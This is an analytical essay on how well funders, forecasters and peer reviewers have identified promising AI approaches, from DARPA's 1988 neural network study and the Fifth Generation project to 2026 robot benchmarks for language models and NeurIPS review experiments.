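The study concluded that neural networks were an important new kind of computing, and that their strength was the ability to learn. It said they might be useful for machine vision, speech recognition, signal processing and robotics, without special software for each task. This was right, and vision and speech were among the first fields that neural networks took over. In the foreword, Lupo predicted that they would be the next major advance in computing. The panels, however, thought it highly unlikely that neural networks would replace rule-based AI, and expected them to find a niche beside it. Neural networks have since replaced hand-written rules in most of AI.

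The panels also saw that nobody knew what would happen when networks grew. The theory of training covered networks with modest numbers of units, but researchers wanted millions. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director for research, admitted in 1988 that the agency was gambling. In an interview quoted in Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), Fields described the belief that "large neural nets on large problems will show large performance" and said that the theory was not good enough to support it. Nobody had the means to check that belief in 1988, but AlexNet and large language models later showed it was correct.

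The study's strongest warning was that without better hardware, the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", as it had in the 1960s and 1970s. The panels measured speed in connections processed per second, with each connection taking one multiplication and one addition. The tools of 1988 managed about 10⁷, while the panels estimated 10⁹ for a fly and 10¹⁶ for a human.

Yet the applications the panels had seen used only a small part of the existing capacity, and most ran on cheap personal computers. The warning was therefore based on a sound guess about what more ambitious networks would need, not on these applications.

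The panels were much less successful at forecasting which hardware would meet the need. They thought ordinary digital chips would be enough for small networks in the near term, but larger networks would need something new. They had high hopes for analogue chips, which represent each weight by a physical quantity such as electrical resistance and so need no separate memory for it. Further off, they expected optical devices that store the weights in holograms. They forecast that such technologies would reach speeds of about 10¹² connections per second within five or six years.

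Intel developed an analogue neural network chip, but Alspector and Dietterich describe how the steady progress of ordinary digital chips made such specialised hardware obsolete. Dan Hammerstrom, whose company designed a rival neural network chip, explains in the same article that few people bothered with new designs because they could double their performance for the price by waiting for the next generation of ordinary chips.

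If each connection takes two calculations, the graphics cards that trained AlexNet could process up to about 1.5 × 10¹² connections per second, slightly more than the study forecast. Government supercomputers had reached such speeds around the end of the 1990s, but home computers reached them at least 15 years later than the panels expected, using chips designed for video games.

The study's general conclusions also omit the other shortage, training data. The sonar network had learned from 104 examples, and AlexNet needed 1.2 million. If the panel had asked what data a network would need, as well as how fast it would have to run, it might have recommended collecting a large set of labelled images 20 years before ImageNet. This would have been expensive with 1980s cameras and disks, but DARPA had more money than Fei-Fei Li had when she built ImageNet.

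### The money

The study produced a plan requesting $390 million over eight years. Pennisi, in *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*, puts the figure at more than $400 million. Widrow had wanted to request five times as much. At a conference in July 1988, Lupo said the technology was more important than the atom bomb.

DARPA approved $33 million. A trade journalist cited by Olazaran attributed its caution to the some $500 million it had put into AI over the previous ten years. Accounts differ on how long the money was to last. *The Nation* (Los Angeles Times, 1988) reported 17 months, with any further money depending on the results, while Olazaran gives 28 months. That is between about $14 million and $23 million a year, compared with the $49 million a year in the plan. According to the National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999),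 DARPA was spending $187 million a year on AI in 1988. Even the smaller programme was roughly a tenth of that, which was a serious commitment.

The new programme's first job was to compare neural networks with rival techniques. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* describes tests comparing their speed, accuracy and cost with those of Bayesian classifiers, a standard statistical method for sorting things into categories. The tasks were recognising sonar signals, continuous speech and military targets. In effect, DARPA paid people to answer Feynman's question about other techniques, which was an excellent decision for an agency whose advisers were mostly enthusiasts.

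Alspector and Dietterich say that the evaluations showed the "clear superiority" of neural networks, and that DARPA extended the programme to eight years in all. Some caution is warranted because Joshua Alspector designed neural network chips and sat on the study's hardware panel, and especially because most of the field moved to other methods in the 1990s. One of these was the support vector machine, which separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. It displaced neural networks for over a decade, though Alspector and Dietterich trace it partly to theoretical results from this period of neural network research.

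Funding then declined until DARPA started a Deep Learning programme in 2009. The best example of a deep network at the time was one that Hinton and two colleagues had published in 2006. DARPA recognised the approach three years before the ImageNet result persuaded most others.

DARPA was probably right not to pay the full $390 million in 1988. More money would have paid for more researchers and perhaps more data, but no neural network budget could have brought forward two decades of progress in chips. The decline in funding in the 1990s is harder to defend, because a few million dollars a year would have kept a small group working on deeper networks while the hardware improved.

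### The perceptron loses its funding

DARPA had turned away from neural networks once before. In 1957 Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University invented the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights. With two inputs, a perceptron unit answers yes when

$$w_1x_1+w_2x_2>\theta$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the weights and $\theta$ is a threshold. Suppose the unit should say yes when exactly one input is 1 and the other is 0. Then $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be larger than $\theta$. It must say no when both inputs are 0, so $\theta$ cannot be negative. But then $w_1+w_2$ is larger than $\theta$ too, and the unit wrongly says yes when both inputs are 1. No choice of weights works. Minsky and Seymour Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. A second layer of units solves the problem, but nobody then had a good way to train one.

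Olazaran interviewed two officials from the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main backer, and found that the money had dried up before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. One of them, Marvin Denicoff, said that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more money "well before" the book. A neural network group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up when its funding ran out in 1966. This evidence contradicts the usual story, which the 1989 DARPA study also tells, that the book ended the funding.

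Denicoff's explanation was that Rosenblatt did not offer a large practical benefit. US science budgets had also begun growing more slowly around 1965, and officials were asking for quicker results. The other naval official, Marshall Yovits, thought a large perceptron would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. Minsky and Papert said that one of their motives was to stop money and effort going into work they saw as misleading.

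Yovits was probably right about the large machine. But in the 1960s the approach lacked a way to train several layers, and looking for one took mathematics and a modest computer. Denicoff remembered the naval office's grants as around $40,000 or $50,000, which would have been enough. By one estimate that Olazaran cites, DARPA provided about 75% of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, and it had chosen the rival approach of programming computers to manipulate symbols by rules. A researcher it turned down had almost no other source of funding.

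It is easy to judge the officials unfairly. Denicoff recalled how many times researchers had said they needed only one more year or one more million dollars. Most were presumably wrong, and nothing on paper would have shown that Rosenblatt was the exception.

### Smaller bets that paid off

DARPA's 1971 speech programme set researchers a goal and let them choose the method. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started it against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words from any speaker. Advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, with fewer than 10% errors in meaning, within five years.

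Two teams at Carnegie Mellon University went in quite different directions. One built a system in which separate modules for sounds, words and grammar wrote their guesses on a shared "blackboard". The other, James Baker and Raj Reddy, used a hidden Markov model, which treats the sound of speech as the visible result of a hidden sequence of words. Given a recorded sound *A*, the program looks for the message *M* that maximises

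$$P(A\mid M)\,P(M)$$

The first factor is the probability that someone saying *M* would produce that sound, and the second is the probability that anyone would say *M* at all. The program estimates both from recorded examples.

HARPY combined ideas from both teams. Alspector and Dietterich say it surpassed the goals, though the tests involved only five speakers. But DARPA cancelled the follow-up after the dispute over the scoring, so the agency set up the competition well and then failed to recognise the winner. Hidden Markov models became the basis of practical speech recognition for decades, and companies such as IBM carried on the work.

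DARPA learned from this, and when it returned to speech research in 1984, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance. Annual evaluations spread the best methods quickly. According to the National Research Council, they may also have reduced the variety of approaches by leading everyone to adopt the current winner.

The other way to leave a method open is to make room for someone who disagrees with the plan, as DARPA did with Daphne Koller. In the late 1990s Koller was a junior professor at Stanford who wanted to reason with probabilities, but the DARPA programme she approached relied mostly on symbolic logic. Over several technical conversations, she persuaded the programme manager, Dave Gunning, to give her some money anyway. Her methods worked better with uncertain information about how people, places and organisations were connected. After the attacks of September 2001, DARPA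 wrote them into its call for a new programme on finding terrorist networks.

Koller tells the story herself in Alspector and Dietterich's article, which Gunning helped to organise. There is no reason to doubt it, but such articles leave out researchers who had similar conversations and came away with nothing. It is also a smaller success than the others, because Koller's work founded a lively area of research but did not become a dominant way of building intelligent machines.

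The US Air Force backed an idea that looked odder. In the 1970s, Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, proposed that individual brain cells seek something like pleasure and avoid something like pain, and that machines built from similar units might learn in the same way. The Air Force paid for a project at the University of Massachusetts to test the idea. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton worked on it, kept the idea of learning from reward, and developed it into modern reinforcement learning, for which they won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Developers now use the same basic idea to train reasoning models.

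Both men sat on the theory panel of DARPA's neural network study, but the study's overview lists three kinds of training and omits reinforcement learning. A summary written for a funder can leave out an approach that later becomes important, even when the funder's advisers include experts on it.

In 2004, when most machine learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a programme on neural computation under Hinton. The programme was small by DARPA's standards and paid for a scattered group, including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, to meet regularly and share ideas. Hinton's 2006 paper and the CIFAR-10 photographs came out of this period. CIFAR had helped bring Hinton to Canada in 1987, so in 2004 it was partly backing a person it already knew.

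### Two large bets that disappointed

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build a new kind of computer for AI. The machines would run many processors at once and use logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer deduces what follows from them. One hope was automatic translation. The New York Times reported in June 1992 that Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of the goals and failed to produce technology that its own computer industry wanted. The project's head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said that critics had called it too reckless at the start and were now complaining that it had missed its grand goals.

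The Fifth Generation helped set off an even larger American project. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and fear of Japan helped persuade Congress to fund the work. Roland and Shiman recount the project's history in *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the project between 1983 and 1993, according to records that Roland obtained through a freedom of information request.

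The aim was a machine that could see, hear, speak and think like a human, at ten billion instructions a second. Kahn wanted to develop the basic technologies and see what they made possible. His boss, Robert Cooper, thought that Congress and the armed forces would pay only for products, so the plan promised three: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. Each had a timetable and depended on several technologies that did not exist yet.

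The Navy got useful planning software, but DARPA cancelled the vehicle and the pilot's assistant. According to Roland and Shiman, expert systems and computer vision had looked the most promising at the start but were the greatest disappointments. Speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals. A program for scheduling military transport, added late, supposedly saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything the programme had spent on AI.

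Roland and Shiman think that Strategic Computing failed because its parts never connected. A self-driving vehicle needed fast computers, working vision and a good expert system at the same time. If a product needs five new components, and each independently has a 70% chance of being ready on schedule, the chance that all five will be ready is only 17% (0.7⁵). Management made this worse, because DARPA tried at least eight schemes for running the programme and the people in charge kept leaving.

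Still, both projects had chosen a poor approach as well as a poor plan. They relied heavily on people writing down knowledge as facts and rules, and a small change in practice could make an expert system built this way useless. They also put money into special computers for AI just as ordinary ones were catching up. In the United States, cheap general-purpose workstations wiped out the makers of machines designed for LISP, then the main American programming language for AI.

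### What separates the good calls from the bad

Four of these programmes have budgets that allow a rough comparison. The figures are in the money of the time.

| Programme | Cost per year | What the funder fixed in advance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech, 1971–1976 | $3 million | A performance target | Produced the method that later won, but DARPA dropped it |
| DARPA neural networks, first phase | $14–23 million | The approach, and rivals to test it against | Right approach, more than 20 years early |
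| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | About $40 million | Logic programming on new parallel machines | Missed many of its goals |
| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About $100 million | Three products with timetables | Two of the three cancelled |

The disappointing programmes were the biggest, and they had committed to the most before anyone had results. A small programme can change course if its method turns out to be wrong, but a very large one needs contractors, timetables and promises to politicians, so many people depend on the original plan by the time the evidence comes in. DARPA avoided this problem with its neural network programme by paying for a small first phase and a comparison with other methods, even though its advisers had asked for far more.

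It also mattered that later researchers had more than one place to apply, whereas Rosenblatt had much less choice. DARPA's neural network study came from its Tactical Technology Office, which worked on weapons, while its computing office was busy with Strategic Computing. The Air Force could pay for reinforcement learning without asking DARPA, and CIFAR could back Hinton without asking anyone in the United States.

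Other signs did not help identify promising approaches. Fear of foreign competition motivated Strategic Computing and was also one of DARPA's reasons for studying neural networks. Experts were very enthusiastic about expert systems in 1983 and about neural networks in 1988. The speech programme did well despite official advice against it.

Verdicts on these programmes have also changed over time. A historian writing in 1998 could have called the neural network study mistaken, since funding had ended, other methods were ahead and the promised hardware had not arrived. By 2013 the study looked right. Some of the speech programme's own managers thought it had failed, but it now looks like a success. Logic programming could in principle have a similar revival, though its results so far show nothing like the steady gains that neural networks made as they grew.

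The sample is also tiny. The speech programme, the neural network programme, Koller, the Air Force and CIFAR could be counted as five good calls out of five for small or flexible funding. But if such funding succeeded only 55% of the time, five out of five would still happen about 5% of the time. This also assumes the five were picked at random, which survivorship bias makes very unlikely. The bias is stronger for small grants, because a failed $50,000 grant leaves much less of a record than a failed billion-dollar programme. This alone could make large programmes look worse than small ones.

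Agencies also have reasons to let their failures be forgotten. DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's history, but a new office director later decided that the agency should not sponsor it, because a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help the agency's enemies. The funding stopped before the book was finished. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85% of DARPA's attempts fail, which is reasonable for an agency that takes big risks, but the figure is a rough guess and covers far more than AI.

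A fair test needs a full list of candidates, and the almost 300 position papers that DARPA received in 1987 would come close to one for neural networks. If the papers still exist, someone could grade them against what happened over the next 40 years and compare the grades with the panels' judgments at the time.

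## Can anyone name the next approach before it exists?

Japan has graded thousands of its own technology forecasts, which nobody has done for DARPA's 300 position papers. Since 1971, the Japanese government has run a foresight exercise every five years or so, asking experts which technologies will arrive over the next 30 years. Committees of researchers do something similar on a smaller scale, and magazines publish yearly lists after talking to a few experts.

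### Japan's surveys

The Japanese surveys use the Delphi method. Organisers send experts a long list of possible developments and ask when each will happen. In a second round, the experts see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and may change their own. The published forecast is the median date, with half of the answers earlier and half later.

Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, explains that opinions converge in the second round because some respondents move towards the mainstream view. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, found that this happens most with dates. For about a fifth of the topics, the expected date moved later by two or three years. People who have seen the majority's answer may be copying it, so this agreement is not evidence of accuracy.

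Expert panels later reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys, which ran from 1971 to 1992. According to Yokoo, who works at the institute responsible for the surveys, the panels judged that about 70% had come true at least in part. In *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), the Institute for Future Engineering in Tokyo checked 1,596 topics, mostly from the 1997 and 2001 surveys, and again found about 70%.

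Most of these successes were partial. Roughly 20 years after each survey, 28% of the topics from the first had fully come true, but only 10% of those from the fifth, according to the same institute's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011). The later surveys covered more basic science, which may explain some of the drop.

The grading panels could also be generous. In 1992 the experts expected AI that imitates the brain's thought processes by 2017. The panels decided that this had partly come true by the end of 2009, three years before AlexNet. Most AI researchers at the time would have been surprised by that verdict. The panels gave the same verdict on the forecast that scientists would explain the biological basis of human emotion.

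The experts were much better at predicting what people would want than which technology would provide it. In 1971 they forecast a worldwide computer network for booking travel and hotels, and in later surveys they added online libraries and shared virtual spaces. They did not mention the internet by name in any survey. In 1992 they expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, to cover almost every country by 2004, but another technology took its place. They also expected books on optical memory cards and car navigation by fibre-optic gyroscope. For AI this is a serious weakness, because a forecast of "machines that translate speech" could be correct and still give a funder no reason to prefer neural networks to hand-written rules.

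The predicted date for reaching a goal can also keep slipping. In the 1977 survey, experts expected that there would be a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993. In the 1992 survey, one group of experts expected it by 2007 and another by 2011. In the 2009 survey, experts expected such a method to be in general use by doctors by 2032.

Sudden advances are even harder to predict. In the sixth survey, experts expected farm animals to be cloned from ordinary body cells by 2015. Scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned this way, in February 1997, just after the experts had filled in the questionnaire. Yokoo blames the median, which can hide a minority who are right. If five experts answer 1998, 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2030, the published forecast is 2015. A funder looking for new approaches who reads only the summary won't learn that one expert said 1998, though that expert may be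 the most interesting one in the survey for their purpose.

The 70% figure measures precision on a list with many fairly safe topics, so the base rate was high. Recall is unknown because the panels graded what was on the lists, and nobody seems to have counted the important technologies missing from them.

### A magazine's breakthroughs

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) looked for misses in MIT Technology Review's annual list of ten technologies that it expects to have a profound effect on the economy and daily life. Funk took the 40 picks from 2001 and from 2003 to 2005 and looked up their sales, mostly for 2015. Only four had passed $10 billion: data mining, smart electricity grids, biometrics and distributed storage. Fourteen had sales below $100 million, and another seven were too vague for any sales figures to exist.

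Funk also named eight technologies that passed $10 billion in sales by 2015 but never appeared on the magazine's lists, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). Of the magazine's picks, 10% passed $10 billion, or 12% if the seven vague picks are excluded. The lists included at most a third of the technologies that reached that level (four out of 12), because Funk did not try to find every miss.

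These figures are probably too harsh. Funk chose the misses in hindsight, and several of them, such as tablets and e-books, are products rather than technologies. Ten to 14 years is also early to judge a basic technology by its sales. In 2001, the magazine picked natural language processing, the handling of human language by computers. Funk found a market of $1 billion to $5 billion for it, but large language models have since made it look like an excellent pick.

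It still would not have helped anyone choose an approach, since it names a problem that researchers had been working on in several ways for decades. The magazine did name an approach in 2004, when it picked Bayesian machine learning, which works with explicit probabilities. CIFAR began its programme on neural networks the same year, but they do not appear among the 40 picks.

Funk thinks the editors relied too much on university researchers, who tend to name their own fields. Funk suggests following components that are quickly getting better and cheaper, and asking what they will make possible. A 2002 study that Funk cites gives this some support. It judged more than 40% of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 successful, and the forecasts did best where the underlying technology was improving fast. But being judged "successful" is an easier test for a forecast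 than the technology reaching $10 billion in sales.

This method would have suited deep neural networks, which needed cheap computing power more than anything else. It is easy to misuse, though. The panels in DARPA's 1988 study knew that networks needed faster hardware, but favoured the wrong kind. Ray Kurzweil relies heavily on extending past trends, and Luu, who graded the predictions of several well-known futurists, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

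### Six candidates from a committee

Committees can discuss methods in more detail than a survey of a thousand topics allows. In early 2025 a task force of the Computing Community Consortium, a body that helps US computer scientists agree on research goals, held round tables with AI experts and drew up a list of possible successors to today's AI. The definition of an approach used here comes from the resulting report, by Jensen and colleagues.

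Besides having clear boundaries and a method, a candidate had to be "possible, but not necessarily likely" and respond to a specific technical issue, such as a weakness of current systems or a newly available technology. Six candidates met all four criteria.

| Candidate | Basic idea | A main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Neuro-symbolic AI | Combine neural networks with logic and explicit knowledge | Translating between a network's numbers and readable symbols |
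| Neuromorphic AI | Build chips whose parts behave like nerve cells | Results that vary between runs and between machines |
| Embodied AI | Learn by sensing and acting in the physical world | Slow learning, and skills that transfer badly from simulation to reality |
| Multi-agent AI | Divide work among specialised systems that cooperate | Communication, coordination and settling conflicts |
| Human-centred AI | Design systems from the start to work with people and read social cues | Rebuilding the foundations instead of adding a friendlier interface |
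| Quantum AI | Use quantum computers for search, optimisation and simulation | Small machines, and data conversions that can cost more than they save |

A funder can use this list to check for gaps. An agency that funds no neuromorphic computing should at least know why. The obstacles are also useful because they show what a research proposal in each area should address. But the criteria deliberately leave out likelihood, so the list gives no reason to fund one candidate more than another. Jensen and colleagues say that it is not comprehensive and that the next shift may be to something nobody has foreseen. They also want more funding for such research, so they had little incentive to remove candidates.

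The entries are also very broad. A similar committee in 2010 would almost certainly have listed neural networks, since many people were working on them, but it could not have listed the transformer or diffusion models. A funder who backed "neural networks" would still have had to choose among hundreds of projects. All six of the 2025 candidates already had researchers, and some had decades of history. The committee was therefore naming existing alternatives that might grow, which is much easier than naming an approach before it exists.

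One of the six candidates, multi-agent AI, is already hard to classify. Jensen and colleagues contrast it with large language models, but the further reading they suggest is an article by the AI company Anthropic about a team of agents it built from language models. If most multi-agent systems turn out to be built this way, multi-agent AI will have succeeded as an improvement within the current approach.

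### Watching for obstacles to fall

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, suggest asking experts a different kind of question. They point out that surveys about when AI will reach some level are often worded ambiguously, and that the respondents have no training in forecasting. The experts disagree widely, and the surveys don't show why or what would change their minds.

Their method begins by setting milestones. Researchers interview experts about things they know from daily work, then ask a larger group which answers matter most. A machine learning researcher might describe where current methods fail, and a child psychologist might describe abilities that machines lack. Each limitation becomes a milestone, such as learning from far fewer examples.

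The experts then draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A would allow more progress on B. The milestones to watch are those with arrows to many others. Cremer and Whittlestone call them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air, and want to use them to give governments and the public early warning of large social effects. A funder could use the same map to decide what to pay for.

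A map of neural networks drawn in 1995 might have had arrows leading from fast, cheap parallel chips and from very large sets of labelled examples to image recognition, speech recognition and translation. By 2009, anyone watching those two milestones would have seen that Nvidia's chips had reached the first and Fei-Fei Li's ImageNet the second. At that point, a funder could have started paying for experiments with large networks without needing to predict AlexNet.

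That map is easy to draw now. In 1995 many experts would have drawn arrows from better theory or better hand-designed features instead, and a wrong arrow can make a funder wait for something unnecessary. Robotics provides a recent example of a mistaken requirement. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist describes devising tasks that seemed to need a sense of touch, such as putting a key in a lock. The company Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations, and the roboticist said he had "wildly underestimated what's possible".

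Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. Its main advantage over a list is that the experts have to write down what they think depends on what, so others can see where they were wrong. It doesn't identify which approach will overcome an obstacle. A funder could set the obstacle as the goal and leave the approach open, as DARPA did with speech in 1971.

### Are language models a dead end?

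The fiercest current argument about the next approach is over one such arrow. Yann LeCun thinks that human-like intelligence depends on a world model, a system that learns to predict how its surroundings will change. In symbols, a world model *f* takes the current state $s_t$ and a possible action $a_t$, and predicts the next state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t)$$

A robot with a good world model can predict the results of its actions before it takes them. It predicts what would happen if it pushed a cup to the left or lifted it, then picks the sequence of actions whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

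LeCun ran AI research at Meta for 12 years before deciding in November 2025 to leave and build world models at a new company, AMI. AMI reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that large language models are useful and good with sequences of symbols, but will not lead to real intelligence. In his view, a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has learned from all the text online.

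LeCun deserves a hearing because he backed neural networks when most of the field had given up on them. But Hinton had a similar record and has so far been wrong about capsules. The comparison with the child is a good argument that text leaves out much of the physical world, but a weaker argument that language models can't learn the rest, because developers can also train them on images and let them practise. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* notes that the systems people still call language models now handle other kinds of data.

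If LeCun is right, language models should be especially bad at controlling robots. In late 2026 they suddenly became rather good at it. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested language models on ten household and industrial tasks using a simulated humanoid. Each model practised every task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, so it could not succeed just by repeating what had worked during practice.

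Simulated objects can be easier to handle than real ones, so tests on physical robots matter more. The robotics company XDOF tests AI models on 16 tasks using a real two-armed robot, repeating each task 30 times. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra could also unfold a T-shirt, which other models had failed to do in all 143 earlier attempts.

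Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) shows the same pattern across many robot benchmarks. In its combined ranking, language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground has also followed five benchmarks since January 2025, and counts a task as largely solved when the best system succeeds in at least four out of five tries. Systems had largely solved 17% of the tasks in August 2025, 25% in August 2026 and 43% in November 2026. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved, and the robots are slow.

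Anthropic found in its own 2026 tests that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly. They did much better when they gave instructions to a controller already trained to handle the movements, and for humanoids they needed one. LeCun could reasonably reply that if a separate controller keeps the robot upright, the language model may be telling the robot where to go rather than controlling how it moves.

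Still, the results are strong evidence against the claim that language models are a dead end for physical tasks, though much weaker evidence against world models. LeCun claims both that language models will stall and that world models will succeed, and a funder considering world models should care mostly about the second claim. Both approaches might work, or world models might become one part of a system built around a language model.

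"Real intelligence" is too vague a term to settle the question, but some results would be hard to dismiss. LeCun's case would be strongest if a system trained mainly to predict video and sensor readings beat the leading language models at unfamiliar tasks on the same robot, with similar amounts of compute. XDOF expects models to outgrow its current test soon, so this comparison would need a harder one. It would also help LeCun's case if language models stopped improving at physical tasks despite more training.

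Playground has supplied a useful target for the other side. It calculates that if progress continues at the pace since September 2026, the top system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year, for about $12 each. Three months of fast progress is weak evidence for that forecast. But if a language model reached that level by November 2027 while controlling the robot's joints itself, it would be very hard to keep calling the approach a dead end. If it needed a separately trained controller, both sides would probably claim that the result supported them.

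### A wager on the transformer

Many predictions about the next approach are too vague to be proved wrong. Dubach reports in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a group of students there was probably another design to be found that would be as big a gain as the transformer. Altman may well be right, but he gave no date or description that would let anyone check.

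In 2022 Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard, bet Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech that transformers would still lead the field on 1 January 2027. According to *Is attention all you need?*, a Manifold prediction market based on the wager, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still has the best results on that day in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing"; otherwise, Rush wins.

Rush had become interested in S4, a design quite different from the transformer and closer to older recurrent networks. While preparing a talk, Rush had noticed that the core of the transformer had hardly changed in five years, and wondered whether that could last another five. Rush made the bet to show faith that someone in a small laboratory could still invent something radically new.

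By October 2022 Rush already expected to lose the bet. He explained in a podcast episode (Potts, 2022) that companies training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they avoid risky design changes. Chip makers then build hardware to suit the transformer, which makes every rival harder to try. On this account, Frankle could win even if a better design exists, because the outcome depends partly on how research works.

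Less than four weeks before the deadline, Frankle looks very likely to win. Forecasters on Metaculus, which opened a question about this in 2024, put the chance that transformers would still lead at 90% in February 2025 and 98% that November, though only 19 people had taken part. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the chance stood at only 64% in April 2026.

Part of that gap may come from the wording of the terms, which do not define "Transformer-like" or list the benchmarks. Some models send each piece of text to a few of many specialised sub-networks, and Rush ruled that these count as long as the sub-networks are transformers. Models that mix transformer layers with other kinds are a harder case. Rush was also unsure about a diffusion model with a transformer inside it, and told Potts they would have to discuss it. There is also a practical problem, because companies often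 keep the designs of their best models secret.

The wager also doesn't capture the most important new approach since 2022, reasoning models. These are usually transformers, so they count in Frankle's favour, even though developers train them in a new way and they can do things that earlier models could not. One trader on Manifold stopped betting against the transformer for a similar reason, expecting researchers to focus on reinforcement learning instead of new designs. A funder who followed only the odds on this bet would have learned that the transformer was likely to remain dominant, but would have had no warning of o1.

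## Can expert reviewers tell which new work will matter?

Once someone has written an idea down, experts can judge it instead of guessing what ideas might appear. Reviewers score tens of thousands of AI papers and grant proposals every year, long before anyone knows which ones will matter. Researchers can compare many of those scores with other reviewers' scores and with what later happened to the work.

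### How reviewers score papers and proposals

AI researchers publish most new methods at conferences such as NeurIPS (called NIPS until 2018), ICML and ICLR. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (Srinivasan and Morgenstern, 2021) describes the usual steps. The organisers reject some papers without review and send each of the others to three to five reviewers, who don't know who wrote it. The reviewers independently score the paper's technical correctness, interest to the field and writing quality. A senior reviewer, usually called an area chair, then accepts or rejects the paper with a target acceptance rate in mind. Reviewers are mostly unpaid volunteers, and many are students.

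Those criteria do not include whether a paper will start a new approach, so judging reviewers by a paper's later influence means judging them partly on something nobody asked them to assess.

Grant reviewers have less information, because they judge experiments that nobody has done yet. The best evidence comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research. Its panels rank proposals by percentile, and the best proposals get the lowest numbers. As the economist Leila Agha explains in Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, the agency then funds proposals in order of score until the year's money runs out.

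### The same papers, two committees

In 2014 the chairs of NIPS sent 166 submissions to two committees, which independently decided which to accept. They disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. The committees made 87 acceptances in total, and in 43 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. So if the conference had repeated its review with different people, about half of the accepted papers would have been different.

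If each committee had accepted a share *a* of the papers at random, the two would have disagreed on a share $2a(1-a)$ of them. Here *a* was about 26%, which gives 39%. After reading and discussing the papers, the committees disagreed only about a third less than that.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, about 10% of its submissions. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report that the committees disagreed on 23% of the papers and that, as before, about half of the accepted list would change if the review were rerun. One committee accepted 206 papers and the other 195, but only 99 were the same. The true disagreement was probably a bit higher. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) points out that authors had withdrawn 118 of the papers, so the committees could not disagree on them. Without those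 papers the figure is 26.6%, almost the same as in 2014, although the conference had grown a great deal.

In 2021 the two committees' average scores for the same papers had a moderate correlation of 0.59, and Srinivasan and Morgenstern also describe the 2014 reviewers' agreement as moderate. But a conference has to accept or reject each paper, and a moderate correlation leaves many papers so close to the cutoff that a different reviewer could change the decision. Beygelzimer and colleagues think that accepting fewer papers would make the decisions even more arbitrary, which is a problem for a funder who can pay for only a few projects.

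### Do high scores go to papers that matter?

Even if two committees agreed perfectly, both could be wrong. Seven years after the 2014 experiment, the chairs checked how often other researchers had cited the papers. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between reviewers' scores and citations. They also traced where the rejected papers had eventually appeared, and found a correlation among those. They concluded that the process was good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

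Some of this difference is an illusion, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores. When scores hardly differ, they can't predict much. Suppose scores have a correlation *r* with later impact across all submissions, and let *u* be the spread (standard deviation) of scores in some group divided by the spread among all submissions. If scores and impact follow bell curves, the correlation within the group is

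$$r_{\text{group}}=\frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If $r=0.5$ and a conference accepts the top quarter of papers by score, *u* is 0.49 among accepted papers and the correlation falls to 0.27. Among rejected papers, *u* is 0.73 and the correlation is 0.39. So reviewers who were equally skilled at every level would still look worse on accepted papers than on rejected ones, and worse on either group than they really were. This can't fully explain what the chairs found, because the formula predicts a weaker correlation among accepted papers and they found no correlation.

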